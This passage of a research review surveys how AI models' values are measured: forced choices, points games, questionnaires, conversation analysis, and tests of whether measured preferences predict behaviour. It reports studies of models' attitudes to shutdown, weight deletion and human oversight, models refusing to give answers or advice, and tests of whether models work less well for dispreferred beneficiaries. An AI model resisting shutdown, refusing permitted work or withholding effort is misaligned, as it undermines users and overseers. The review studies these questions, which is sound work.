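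Won and colleagues scored each model's decisiveness from 0, for an even split on every dilemma, to 1, for always choosing the same option. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was locked on all 18 dilemmas and scored 0.06. Opus was locked on 11 and scored 0.34. Across the nine models, the share of locked dilemmas correlated with the decisiveness score at −0.986. Much of this correlation follows from the definitions, since a locked dilemma adds almost nothing to the score, so they don't treat it as a finding.

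Won and colleagues got better evidence by changing how they ran the models. Opus's score rose to 0.66 when they sent the same dilemmas through Anthropic's programming interface instead of the subscription command-line app they had used first. DeepSeek's score rose to 0.63 when it could reason before answering. The original low scores were therefore not good evidence of neutral values. Won and colleagues don't claim that the higher scores are the true ones, since reasoning might create a preference as well as uncover one. But the results weaken Mazeika and colleagues' interpretation of position effects as indifference. If Opus had been indifferent, switching from the app to the programming interface should not have made its choices more consistent, unless the switch itself gave it a preference.

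Whether a model chose an option at all also depended on the setting. Through the programming interface, Opus refused to give a one-letter answer in about 10 per cent of trials, which a researcher using only the subscription app would not have seen. Adding a system prompt (a set of standing instructions) for a typical software agent ended the refusals.

To isolate disagreements about values, Won and colleagues counted the dilemmas where two models fell on opposite sides of 50 per cent, each by more than 10 points. A position-locked model sits near 50 per cent, so it rarely enters this count. These dilemmas accounted for 73 to 88 per cent of the measured distance between Grok-3 and each of five other models, although the margins of error are wide with 18 dilemmas. They do not attribute the remaining distance to one model being more deterministic than another, because a weak preference, real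 ambivalence and a position lock can all produce it.

### Five instruments for the same outcomes

Hung tested how much of a measured preference depends on the instrument by putting 15 outcomes to eight models through five instruments. The outcomes all concern the model itself, such as shutdown, human oversight and losing its memory between conversations. The instruments were:

- a forced choice between two outcomes, using Mazeika and colleagues' prompt and a Thurstonian fit;
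- Mikaelson and colleagues' points game, with the size of the cost given in numbers;
- a similar game with the size of the cost given in words;
- a direct question about the rate at which the model would trade one outcome for another; and
- a request to predict which of two outcomes it would choose.

Hung repeated every measurement five times. The instruments use different units, so Hung rescaled each model's scores on each instrument to the same average and spread. The next step used generalisability theory, a method from psychology that divides the variation in a set of scores among its sources:

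| Source of variation | What it represents | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Ranking shared by all models and instruments | 0.1883 | 17.9% |
| Model and outcome | A model's own departures from that ranking, whatever the instrument | 0.0279 | 2.7% |
| Instrument and outcome | Changes that an instrument causes in every model's ranking | 0.3124 | 29.7% |
| Model, instrument and outcome | A model's departures that appear only with a particular instrument | 0.1963 | 18.6% |
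| Residual | Differences between repeats of the same measurement | 0.3279 | 31.1% |

The second and fourth rows cover the differences between the models' rankings. The share of these differences that depends on the instrument is 0.1963 / (0.1963 + 0.0279), or 87.6 per cent. Random error alone would make some of the differences appear to depend on the instrument, so Hung simulated 200 studies in which each model had one fixed set of preferences across all five instruments. In these simulations, that share averaged 27.8 per cent and never exceeded 44.2 per cent.

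The generalisability coefficient, G, estimates how much of the variation in a model's distinctive profile would recur with new instruments and new repeats. With i instruments and r repeats on each,

G = 0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/i + 0.3279/(i × r)).

For five instruments and five repeats, the denominator is 0.0279 + 0.0393 + 0.0131 = 0.0803, so G is 0.348. For one instrument and one repeat, the denominator is 0.5521 and G falls to 0.051. With one instrument, even unlimited repeats would raise G only to 0.0279/0.2242, or 0.124, because repeating a question doesn't remove the effect of how it is asked.

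Researchers often want a coefficient of at least 0.80 before they use a measurement to decide an individual case. To reach 0.80, the two error terms must add up to no more than a quarter of 0.0279, or about 0.0070. With five repeats, a single instrument's error is 0.1963 + 0.3279/5 = 0.2619. Dividing this by 0.0070 gives about 37.5, so a study would need 38 instruments, assuming the other 33 resemble the five that Hung used.

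The analysis requires a score for every combination, so Hung had to leave out three models. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18 per cent of the questions and gave exactly zero for every trading rate Hung could score. Hermes, a model built on Llama, gave usable answers to only 37 per cent of the questions, and Llama 3.1 70B also had missing scores. The results therefore describe only the five more compliant models.

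Those five models also ranked the outcomes in similar ways, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.95, which affects how the 87.6 per cent figure can be interpreted. If every model had the same perfectly stable preferences, no model would have distinctive preferences to measure, and any remaining differences would come from the instruments. Another measure is how much of a model's ranking survives a change of instrument, whether or not other models share it. Adding the shared ranking to the stable part, and the instruments' shared effects to the unstable part, gives 0.2162/0.7249, or about 30 per cent. By this measure, 11 instruments with five repeats would be enough for a coefficient of 0.80. A single instrument is still a poor guide, but a better one than a reader would conclude from the 87.6 per cent figure.

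Rescaling is another problem because it gives a nearly constant set of answers the same spread as any other. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly zero for 96 per cent of the trading rates, so its few other answers strongly influenced its profile for that instrument. This does not explain the overall result, since Hung's figure stayed above 81 per cent with any one instrument removed and above 78 per cent with any one model removed.

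The coefficients behind the average also varied widely by outcome. The coefficient was 0.894 for human oversight, 0.769 for receiving criticism and 0.746 for the properties of a successor model. It was zero for deleting the model's weights, losing memory, having less computing power and leaving a distressing conversation. A zero means only that the instruments did not reliably distinguish between the models, which would also happen if all the models had the same attitude to the outcome.

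Hung did the study alone during a research sprint in August 2026, collected the main data in 102 minutes through one service, and had no time to build a planned test of behaviour. The study is the most direct estimate of how much the instrument matters, but someone should repeat it with more models before anyone relies on the exact percentages.

### Ratings, choices and free answers

Language models are mostly used to write text, not to choose between options. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings, choices and written answers for the same 5,144 situations, taken from four existing collections. In separate requests, a model rated each suggested response on a scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me", chose between pairs of responses presented in both orders, and wrote an answer without seeing any suggestions. It later chose between its own answer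 and the suggested ones.

The results could differ between question formats even for a single situation. Asked about a divorce, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to advice about personal growth and building a support network. When it compared the responses in pairs, a different response won all eight comparisons. When GLM-4.7 wrote its own answer, it recommended consulting a divorce lawyer and making a plan.

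Chetvergov and colleagues tested 35 configurations of open models, including 15 base models that had not gone through post-training. Only 17 gave enough usable ratings and choices to compare. In 10 of these, the ratings predicted the choices and the result met every condition the researchers had set in advance. The typical model in this group chose the response it had rated higher about 73 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. In the other seven, choices also tended to follow ratings in all four collections, but the results failed other conditions, such as the minimum number of usable answers, so they do not count as evidence against the relationship.

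The researchers used software to score each response for ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including security, benevolence and power. They then ranked the values separately for each model's ratings, choices and written answers. The median rank correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and written answers, and 0.43 between ratings and written answers.

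Models may express different values when they write, but the scoring could also produce this pattern. The ratings and choices concern the same suggested responses, so any mistake in scoring a response affects both rankings. Written answers are new text, so scoring them introduces new mistakes. The scoring programs also gave different results. One detected no values in 47 per cent of the written answers, while another detected several in 96 per cent. Chetvergov and colleagues therefore draw no firm conclusion about whether the three kinds of answer express the same values.

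The models' preference for their own answers was much clearer. A model scored 1 if it chose its own answer in both orders, −1 if it chose the suggested response in both, and 0 if its choice changed with the order. The median score was 0.79 across the 17 configurations that met the conditions for this test. This shows that what a model writes is consistent with what it later chooses, but its values may not be the reason. The model might recognise its own style, or its answer might suit the situation better than the suggestions. One could separate these explanations by having a model choose between two of its own answers that express different values.

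The order of the options affected choices in all 18 configurations that met the conditions for testing it. Ten leaned towards the option labelled "A" and eight towards "B", so researchers can't apply the same correction to every model.

### Changing the writing task

In ordinary use, models often have to make judgements as part of a larger task. Trhlik and colleagues gave five models the same choices while they were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also without a writing task. The models could reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing. The two main experiments, published in June 2026, produced more than 1.2 million choices.

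In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on traits such as life expectancy and "better vibes". For Llama 3.3 70B, switching from one writing task to another significantly changed the choices in 37 per cent of tests. Rephrasing the question did so in 10 per cent, and changing the temperature did so in 5 per cent, about the rate expected by chance.

The second experiment used 50 outcomes similar to those of Mazeika and colleagues, with a separate set of utilities for each task. The order of outcomes was broadly similar across tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of tasks. The correlation was still high because outcomes moved by only two or three places on average.

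Small changes in a model's rankings can still reverse an important comparison. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three settings.

Exchange rates changed more than rankings. Trhlik and colleagues calculated each exchange rate by setting the utility of "no change" to zero and dividing the utility of one outcome by that of another. Across the five settings, the largest rate for the typical pair of outcomes was 2.47 times the smallest. For exchanges between money and human life, the largest was 1.89 times the smallest.

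In Mazeika and colleagues' method, a small shift in utility can produce a large change in the exchange rate. If utility rises as 0.5 times the logarithm of quantity, and a new writing task raises the curve for one good by 0.45 relative to another, the exchange rate between them changes by a factor of e^(0.45/0.5) = e^0.9, or about 2.5. The same shift has a modest effect on choices. If each outcome's utility has a standard deviation of 0.5, as in the earlier example of a Thurstonian model, choices between two outcomes that had been split 50 to 50 would split 74 to 26.

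Trhlik and colleagues calculated their ratios without such a curve, but those ratios have a similar weakness: a small change in a small utility can change the ratio a lot. If two outcomes have utilities of 1.0 and 0.2, and the smaller falls to 0.1, their ratio doubles from 5 to 10. Comparing the highest and lowest of five estimates also exaggerates the effect, since sampling error would separate them even if the task made no difference. For the typical pair of outcomes, the average change between two settings was smaller, about 1.55-fold.

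A model's answers may change between settings even if its preferences do not. A model writing a Reddit post may be predicting what Reddit users would say, and a model writing a video script has to write in the presenter's voice. The values expressed might then belong to the imagined speaker. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the tasks change a model's preferences or its guess about what the user wants. But they argue that asking without a writing task does not avoid the problem. The bare question led to formal, essay-like reasoning, and only the Reddit setting produced utilities further from those in the other settings.

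### No stable value, or a value measured badly

These results could mean that a model has no preference until a question produces one, or that it has a preference that each measurement method distorts in its own way. If the second reading is right, answers should change mainly when the model prefers one option only slightly, and different methods should point to the same underlying ranking.

Models tend to change their answers when the options represent similar values. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) tested eight models on dilemmas presented in five ways. Depending on the model, all five answers agreed in 57 to 69 per cent of cases. This is a strict test, since a model that gave its usual answer 91 per cent of the time would give it all five times in only 62 per cent of cases. Agreement was nearly complete when the dilemma set pleasure against concern for all people,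 which are far apart in Schwartz's theory of values. It was lowest for values that are close together in the theory, such as concern for all people and security.

Some tests are also less sensitive to wording than others. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that rewording the prompt changed scores on a psychological questionnaire by 9.3 per cent of their average, but changed decisions in concrete scenarios by only 2.5 per cent. The variation in questionnaire scores is therefore not good evidence that the models lack values. The more consistent scenario results don't prove that the scenarios measure values correctly, because a test can have the same bias every time.

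The evidence for a common ordering is mixed. The correlations in *STONIC* fit a single underlying ordering that correlates at 0.79 with ratings, 0.92 with choices and 0.54 with written answers. Multiplying these numbers in pairs gives 0.73 for ratings and choices, 0.43 for ratings and written answers, and 0.50 for choices and written answers. But a good fit is almost guaranteed with three adjustable numbers and only three results.

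Hung's five instruments provide a better test. The ranking from forced choices correlated at 0.99 with the ranking from the models' predictions of their own choices, and the two points games correlated at 0.86 with each other. But the correlations between forced choices and the games were only 0.01 and −0.29. A single ordering cannot explain these results. If forced choices reflected that ordering almost perfectly, the games would be nearly unrelated to it, and independent errors in the two games would not make them agree so closely.

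The correlation of 0.01 is based on only 15 outcomes, so the true correlation could be as high as 0.5. Hung also can't rule out that the scores from the game with verbal descriptions are reversed. That seems unlikely, because correcting them would make the results of two very similar games disagree almost completely.

The instruments may disagree because they measure different things. In a forced choice, the model picks which outcome is better. The points games measure how bad a consequence has to be before the model stops collecting points. A model that ranks shutdown last in a forced choice might still accept shutdown in the game because it is following the instruction to maximise its points. Both results could be stable facts about the model, even though neither predicts the other.

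The evidence for stable values is strongest for broad orderings and a few particular outcomes. Models rank the same outcomes near the top and bottom across writing tasks, their ratings usually predict their choices, and different measurement methods give similar results about human oversight. The evidence is weakest for exchange rates between lives in different countries. GPT-4o stopped ranking the countries when it could answer "No preference", and in other models the rates for human life changed with the writing task. There may be no single correct rate for better measurement to find.

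The changes followed a pattern, though. All five of Trhlik and colleagues' models leaned more towards the Global South when writing a video script, and more towards the Global North when they had no writing task. A model could have a stable tendency to favour different things in different settings. Averaging across settings or instruments would then hide that tendency, and the result would depend on which ones the researcher included. Combining 38 instruments to get a reliable measurement would have this problem, because the calculation treats every disagreement between them as error.

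## Questionnaires and values read from generated text

To describe a model's values, a researcher needs a list of values the model might have. Some researchers take the list from human psychology and question the model about every entry, while others build it from what the model writes. No model can score highly on a value that is missing from the list, and dividing one value into five can make each of the five look unimportant. The list is therefore part of the interpretive structure, just as the wording of a question is.

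### Schwartz's ten values

Many studies of language models borrow Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which originally had ten. They form a circle:

- self-direction (independent thought and action)
- stimulation (novelty and excitement)
- hedonism (pleasure)
- achievement (personal success)
- power (status and control)
- security (safety and order)
- conformity (obedience and restraint)
- tradition (respect for custom)
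- benevolence (care for people close to oneself)
- universalism (concern for all people and for nature), which sits next to self-direction again.

Neighbouring values on the circle have compatible motives, and values on opposite sides conflict. Someone who cares a great deal about novelty will usually care less about obedience. A later version of the theory divides the circle into 19 narrower values.

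Psychologists measure these values with portrait questionnaires. Each item describes a person, such as someone who thinks it important to take care of those close to them, and respondents rate how much that person is like them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). The scorer averages the items for each value, then centres the scores by subtracting the respondent's average over the whole questionnaire. For example, if one person averages 5 on benevolence, 4 on power and 4.5 overall, and another averages 3, 2 and 2.5, both end up with 0.5 for benevolence and −0.5 for power. Centring removes a general habit of giving high or low answers, but centred scores show only how much each value matters to a respondent relative to their other values.

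There is a great deal of evidence for the circle in people. *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024) takes its human comparison data from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. Some of this carries over to language models, since the portraits are ordinary text and the human results give a pattern to compare with. But the circle describes differences between people. People who rate power higher than others tend to rate universalism lower, and a single set of answers from one model contains no such differences. Rozen and colleagues also note that people with competing values may feel stress and indecision, which gradually makes their values more coherent. A model may never go through this process. A link between scores and behaviour in people also doesn't establish one in models.

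### Whether models reproduce the circle

Rozen and colleagues gave a 57-item portrait questionnaire to six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, hundreds of times each. They calculated how strongly each pair of values correlated across conversations and drew maps on which correlated values lie close together. They rotated each map to match the human one as closely as possible and added up the remaining squared distances, so a perfect match would score 0.

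With plain instructions and the temperature at zero, GPT-4 scored 0.92 and Gemini Pro 0.87. The models tended either to give almost the same answers every time or to rate portraits of the same value differently. Rozen and colleagues conclude that one can't treat language models as individuals with a coherent set of priorities. This seems right for the models with inconsistent ratings, but a model that gives identical answers in every conversation is stable. It fails the test only because its answers vary too little to correlate.

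The fit improved greatly when the prompt also told the model to answer as a person with one particular value, such as "obeying all rules and laws". GPT-4's score fell to 0.23 and Gemini Pro's to 0.11. The models rated the named value highest, its neighbours nearly as high, and the values on the far side of the circle lowest. In five of the six models, the ratings roughly followed a sine wave around the circle.

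A wave of this kind is enough to produce the circle. Suppose a character anchored at angle a rates the value at angle i as cos(i − a). If the anchors are spread evenly, the correlation between the values at angles i and j across all the characters is

correlation = cos(i − j).

With 19 values evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours are about 19 degrees apart and correlate at 0.95. Values a quarter of the way round are uncorrelated, and opposite values correlate at −1. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these models have learned which values go together in people, since the prompt named only one value and the models filled in the rest. But these values belong to the many characters the models were assigned, so the result provides little evidence about the assistant's values when it isn't assigned a character.

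### Answers that ignore the question

A respondent can answer consistently without paying attention to what an item means. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, measured this in 56 models, using questionnaires and tasks about personality and attitudes to risk. Their method relies on reverse-keyed items, where agreement indicates less of the trait. On a neuroticism scale, "I worry about things" is an ordinary item and "I keep my cool" is a reverse-keyed one. They write an answer as

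answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise,

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's level of the trait, k is 1 for an ordinary item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one, and b is a bias towards high or low numbers whatever the item says.

Suppose two models answer two items on a scale from 1 to 5. The first answers 4 to "I worry about things" and 2 to "I keep my cool", which gives θ = 4 and b = 0. The second answers 4 to both, which gives θ = 3 and b = 1. The first model looks somewhat neurotic, while the second only tends to pick 4. A questionnaire without reverse-keyed items would give them the same score.

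If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those who score high on ordinary items will score low on reverse-keyed ones. For neuroticism, the correlation between the two scores was −0.82 in a sample of 20,993 people and +0.68 across the 56 models. The share of the differences between respondents that comes from bias is (1 + correlation)/2, or 9 per cent for people and 84 per cent for models. Over all five personality traits, the share ranged from 9 to 16 per cent in people and from 81 to 90 per cent in models. Meyer and colleagues found less bias in the ten proprietary models, but still more than in the average person.

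These percentages describe differences between models, so, like Hung's figures, they would miss a strong trait that all the models shared. The models don't seem to share one, though, because most of their estimated traits were close to the midpoint of the scale.

The finding also applies less directly to Schwartz's values. Portrait questionnaires have no reverse-keyed items, but centring subtracts any bias that affects every answer equally. A model that adds 1 to every rating still ranks the values in the same order. Centring can't help if the bias pushes many answers to the end of the scale, where differences disappear, or if a model gives the same number every time, as five of the 56 models did. Meyer and colleagues say their results may not extend beyond personality and risk.

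*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) is more favourable to questionnaires. It reports that repeated testing reveals stable information specific to each model, although models are harder to identify from their answers when the language changes. It concludes that profiles are "neither arbitrary prompt artefacts nor prompt invariant". This is compatible with Meyer and colleagues' finding that a model's response bias is fairly stable, because one could recognise a model by its tendency to choose high numbers without learning what it values.

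*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) makes the stronger claim that advanced models have a "crystallized value core" and do not reflect the diversity of human values. It tested 106 models with questions based on Schwartz's theory and the World Values Survey. It also finds that a model's answers vary when the same question is repeated, so it treats the model's values as a distribution. The core could come from predicting what most people would approve of, as could the similarity that Mazeika and colleagues found between the utilities of capable models.

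### Items that reveal what they measure

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared eight open models' questionnaire answers with the probabilities the models gave to longer replies. The replies came from a set of 104 real queries with five candidate replies each. In an earlier study, 681 people had rated how close these replies were to their own thinking and filled in a portrait questionnaire. A reply was tagged with a value if its ratings correlated with people's questionnaire scores for that value at 0.3 or more in either direction. Song and colleagues then scored each model on a value by averaging the log-probabilities it gave to all the replies with that tag.

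Two portrait questionnaires gave similar rankings of a model's values, with an average correlation of 0.74. The rankings from generation probabilities correlated with the questionnaire rankings at only 0.31 and 0.28. On the 40-item questionnaire, the value an item measured explained 53 per cent of the variation in a model's answers, compared with 23 per cent expected from random grouping. For the longer replies, the value measured explained about 4 per cent, no more than chance.

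Song and colleagues think the questionnaires look consistent because their items reveal which value is being measured. When asked whether an item measured a given value, the models scored about 0.7 out of 1 for accuracy on the questionnaires but 0.1 on the queries and replies. A program that only compares the meanings of sentences matched about four in five questionnaire items to the right value. A model could therefore recognise a question about benevolence and give the answer that its training favoured.

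The experiment shows only that the models were able to do this. Gemma 3 4B was the worst at recognising the values, yet it answered the questionnaire more consistently than GPT-OSS-120B, which was nearly the best at recognising them. Perhaps the models simply give similar answers to similarly worded items.

The probability scores are also open to doubt. A correlation of 0.3 means that a value accounts for only 9 per cent of the variance in people's ratings of a reply, so even someone with firm values might react quite differently to two replies with the same tag. The formula also treats replies that people with a value liked the same as replies they disliked, so a reply that power-seekers reject could raise a model's score for power. A reply's total probability falls as it gets longer, so differences in length could affect the ranking unless one corrects for them. The low correlations show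 that the two methods give different results, but they are not good evidence that the probabilities are closer to the truth.

When Song and colleagues gave models personas, such as an elderly or right-wing person, the questionnaire scores moved in the same direction as real differences between Europeans in 62 of 80 comparisons. They also moved about three times as far as those differences. The probability scores moved in the right direction in 40 of 80 comparisons, no better than chance. Questionnaires therefore seem to overstate how well a model imitates a group of people.

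### Values in ordinary conversations

Researchers can avoid questionnaires by studying what a model writes for its users. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) did this at Anthropic in *Values in the Wild*, using a random sample of 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025, most of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used a language model to remove conversations that were mainly about facts, which left 308,210. Claude then described the values the assistant had shown in each one, using labels of one to four words, such as "intellectual honesty". To protect privacy, no person read the conversations.

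The labels included 3,307 different values. Huang and colleagues grouped similar ones with a clustering program, then grouped the groups, and edited the names by hand. The resulting tree had five top-level categories: practical, epistemic (concerned with knowledge and reasoning), social, protective and personal. Practical and epistemic values made up more than half of all occurrences.

| Value | Share of conversations in which Claude expressed it |
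|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 23.4% |
| Professionalism | 22.9% |
| Transparency | 17.4% |
| Clarity | 16.6% |
| Thoroughness | 14.3% |

Other values depended heavily on the task. "Healthy boundaries" was unusually common in relationship advice, as was "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. Claude also sometimes expressed the same value as the user. When the user had expressed a value, Claude did this in 20.1 per cent of cases where it supported the user and 1.2 per cent of cases where it strongly resisted them. Some of this mirroring may come from the method, because the labelling model's instructions included looking for places where the assistant endorsed the user's values.

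Human reviewers judged that the labels fitted the conversations 98.8 per cent of the time. This is reassuring, but many different labels can fit the same conversation, so it doesn't show that another reader would have chosen the same ones. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may be especially inclined to find helpfulness, because its training emphasised it. They define a value as a consideration that appears to influence a response, and do not claim to have found an intrinsic property of the model.

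### From frequency to priority

A model may express a value often because users often ask for things that call for it. Imagine 1,000 conversations. In 970, the request is harmless and the model helps. In the other 30, helping would cause harm, and the model refuses 27 times. Helpfulness then appears in 973 conversations, about 36 times as many as harm prevention, even though the model chooses harm prevention in 90% of the conversations where the two conflict. The counts depend on the requests a model receives as well as on its values, and only conflicts show which value it puts first.

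*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang et al., 2025) compares twelve models' answers to queries designed around such conflicts, using values from Huang and colleagues' list. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, an author who signs as Tim describes using 43,960 of these queries to rank 3,302 values for each model. An automatic grader had scored how strongly each answer expressed the two conflicting values, and Tim and his collaborators treated each query as a contest between those values.

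They fitted a Bradley–Terry model, the same kind of model that links reward scores to human choices, with an extra term for queries whose wording favoured one side. One can write it as

ln[P(v beats w) / P(w beats v)] = θ_v − θ_w + βz,

where θ_v and θ_w are the strengths of the two values, z is 1 if the wording favours v, −1 if it favours w and 0 if it is neutral, and β is the effect of the wording. For GPT-4.1-mini, "dramatic craft" had a strength of 1.71 and "narrative restraint" −0.02. With neutral wording, the formula predicts that dramatic craft wins 85 per cent of the time. For Grok-4 the strengths were 3.69 and −3.41, which gives 99.9 per cent.

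To test the rankings, they repeatedly fitted the strengths to 90 per cent of the contests and predicted the rest. Accuracy ranged from 62.4 per cent for o4-mini to 88.1 per cent for Grok-4, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 85.6 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Each value appears in only about 27 queries on average, so the estimates for individual values must be rough. Low accuracy could mean that a model has no general priorities, that its priorities are close together, or that the grader was inconsistent.

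The ranking looks very different from the list of frequencies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked respect for copyright very highly, although that value is not among the ten that Claude expressed most often. It may rarely come up but take priority over other values when it does.

High accuracy still doesn't guarantee that the strengths measure priorities. Some values may be easier for a grader to find in any answer, and these would win comparisons whatever the model's priorities. In one query, a user who claimed to be helping the police with a suspected child predator asked how to recover deleted files. The two values being compared were "legal justice" and "experience sharing". Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined and referred the user to the police. The grader gave 2 out of 6 for legal justice and 0 for experience sharing, so legal justice won. But caution, which was not one of the options, seems to explain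 the refusal better than either value.

Huang and colleagues built the value vocabulary from Claude's conversations, but for Grok-4 and the OpenAI models it is fixed in advance. If Grok-4 often expresses a value that Claude never does, the ranking cannot include it.

### Short decisions and long arguments

A model's priorities may also depend on how much it writes. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* compared short and long answers to 1,360 everyday dilemmas, using five families of small models. For the short answers, the model chose one of two actions, each linked to a set of values. In one dilemma, a woman with a terminal illness could announce it on social media, which would serve honesty and courage, or keep it to herself for the sake of privacy. An algorithm designed to rate players in team games then rated the values, treating each action as a team of values.

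In the long version, the model had to write 5, 10 or 20 arguments and put those for its preferred values first. GPT-4o labelled the values in each argument, and a value scored higher the earlier it appeared. With ten arguments, the correlation between the short and long scores was about 0.2 at most. Training models to follow human preferences raised this correlation only slightly.

Long answers to the same dilemmas also differed from one sample to the next, which limits how well any other measure could match them. If two samples of long answers correlate at 0.4, even a perfectly reliable short test of the same values could correlate with them at no more than √0.4, or about 0.63. That much random variation would not explain a correlation as low as 0.2. But the order of arguments may be a poor measure of priority. A writer may open with the easiest point to make, or put all the arguments for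 one side before those for the other. Someone who decides to keep an illness private might still begin with the case for honesty.

### One reply under two vocabularies

The reply about deleted files shows how much depends on the vocabulary. A reader could plausibly label it in these two ways:

| What the reply does | Schwartz's ten values | Labels made up to fit the text |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges that the case is sensitive | Benevolence | Empathy |
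| Declines because the work requires police authority | Conformity | Respect for legal authority |
| Points out that the work requires expertise | No close match | Deference to expertise |
| Wants the evidence to be admissible in court | Security | Procedural correctness |

Schwartz's list doesn't include the concern for expertise, and it puts respect for police authority under the same heading as politeness. Huang and colleagues found a counterpart in their own tree for every one of Schwartz's values, but few of the human lists they examined included epistemic values such as logical coherence. A fixed list helps by making the reader consider what the reply lacks. Because self-direction is on the list, the reader has to ask whether withholding the information counts against it, a question that someone who labels only what is present may never raise.

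Labels made up for each text are also hard to count. The next reply might get "legal compliance" and the one after that "due process", so that one common value looks like three rare ones. Merging similar labels solves this, but the result depends on which ones the researcher merges. In Huang and colleagues' data, thoroughness appeared in 14.3 per cent of conversations, analytical rigour in 5.5 per cent and accuracy in 5.3 per cent. If these three never occurred together, merging them would produce a single value at 25.1 per cent, which would replace helpfulness as Claude's most common value.

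Even with the same list of values, two ways of reading a text can give different results, as the scoring programs in *STONIC* did. In *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025) compared their own method, in which a language model interprets whole statements, with a dictionary of value-related words, a technique that researchers also apply to reward models. In their example, the dictionary assigns self-direction to someone whose goal since childhood has been to become a pilot, because of the word "goal". When they applied both methods to 791 blogs and grouped Schwartz's values into four broad types, the two methods' scores for the same type correlated at only 0.04 to 0.09. Ye and colleagues regard the fact that the correlations are positive as support for their method, but correlations this small mean that one score is almost useless for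 predicting the other.

Researchers can also design a fixed list of values for language models. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes one that includes social responsibility, rule-following, rationality and risk-taking. These values also form a circle, with rule-following opposite risk-taking. Since different lists can produce a circle, finding one doesn't show that Schwartz's ten values are the right terms for describing a model's values.

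## Whether ascribed preferences predict what models do

A description of a model's values is more useful if it predicts behaviour that wasn't used to fit it. Predicting the model's choices between held-out pairs of outcomes is a weak test, because the model is still answering the same kind of question. A harder test is whether preferences measured in one setting predict something else the model does, such as the advice it gives or how well it performs tasks. But such a test assumes that the preferences affect that behaviour, which may be false even if the preferences are real. For example, a surgeon may like some patients more than others and still operate on all of them with equal care.

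### Advice, refusals and accuracy

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, compared one set of measured preferences with several kinds of behaviour. They tested five leading models from two companies, which they did not name. Each model chose between every pair of 72 possible donation recipients, and the researchers turned the choices into ratings with the Elo system used in chess. The models also ranked 36 of the recipients directly. The two rankings correlated at 0.91 to 0.92.

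The models then advised a user on donations or worked on tasks that would earn money for a recipient. These were separate queries, so earlier answers could not influence later ones.

| Behaviour | Correlation with the model's preferences |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two recipients to donate to | 0.94 to 0.98 in all five models |
| Dividing $100,000 among 36 recipients | 0.80 to 0.91 in all five |
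| Refusing more often to advise on less-preferred recipients | 0.57 to 0.83 in all five |
| Accuracy on questions about a passage | 0.55 and 0.64 in two models, −0.24 in one, no significant link in two |

The advice results are impressive, but asking a model what it prefers is close to asking what it would advise. A model asked which charity it prefers may answer by judging which does more good, and that is also a sensible basis for advice. Still, the match was not guaranteed, since the films that models prefer are only weakly related to the ones they would recommend to a general audience. Slama and colleagues also told the models that the decision was subjective, which reduced refusals but may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences.

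The refusals are harder to explain by similar wording, since a refusal names no favourite. The reasons models gave for refusing also varied with their preferences. For three of the models, 96 to 99 per cent of refusals to advise on the most-preferred quarter of recipients called the choice a personal decision, compared with 51 to 61 per cent for the least-preferred quarter. One possible explanation is that the less-preferred recipients were more controversial, and that training made the models both rate them lower and avoid discussing them.

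In the task-performance test, models answered yes/no questions about a passage and were told in the prompt that correct answers would let the user donate prize money to a named recipient. In one model, accuracy rose fairly consistently with preference (a correlation of 0.64), but only from 88.9 per cent for the least-preferred recipients to 89.5 per cent for the most-preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. Another model showed a negative correlation, which was statistically significant on a smaller set of questions but not on this one.

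Slama and colleagues found no significant effect in any model on two sets of longer tasks, which required web searches, programming tools or computer hacking. These tests could have missed a small effect, because they compared only five preferred and five dispreferred recipients and ran each task five times per recipient. The 16 hacking tasks gave 400 runs for each group. If about half of the runs succeeded and all were independent, chance would often produce a gap of several percentage points, so the test could not reliably detect a difference of half a point.

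Slama and colleagues suggest that training to be helpful may overwhelm any preference about who benefits. Alternatively, the preferences may be associations learned from text, which shape what a model writes about a charity without affecting how well it performs when that charity benefits. If the first explanation is right, preferences should affect performance more in models with less helpfulness training, but nobody has yet run this comparison.

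### Preferred outcomes as incentives

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked whether models work better for outcomes they prefer. They first repeated Mazeika and colleagues' forced-choice procedure on seven recent models, with outcomes about religions, countries, animal species and government policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average.

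The models then wrote persuasive essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a contest in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged each pair of entries without seeing what the sponsor had promised.

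A null result could mean that the models cannot vary their effort or that the judges cannot detect the variation, so Zhou and Ackerman also changed the prompt in other ways.

| Comparison | Share of decided comparisons won by the first version |
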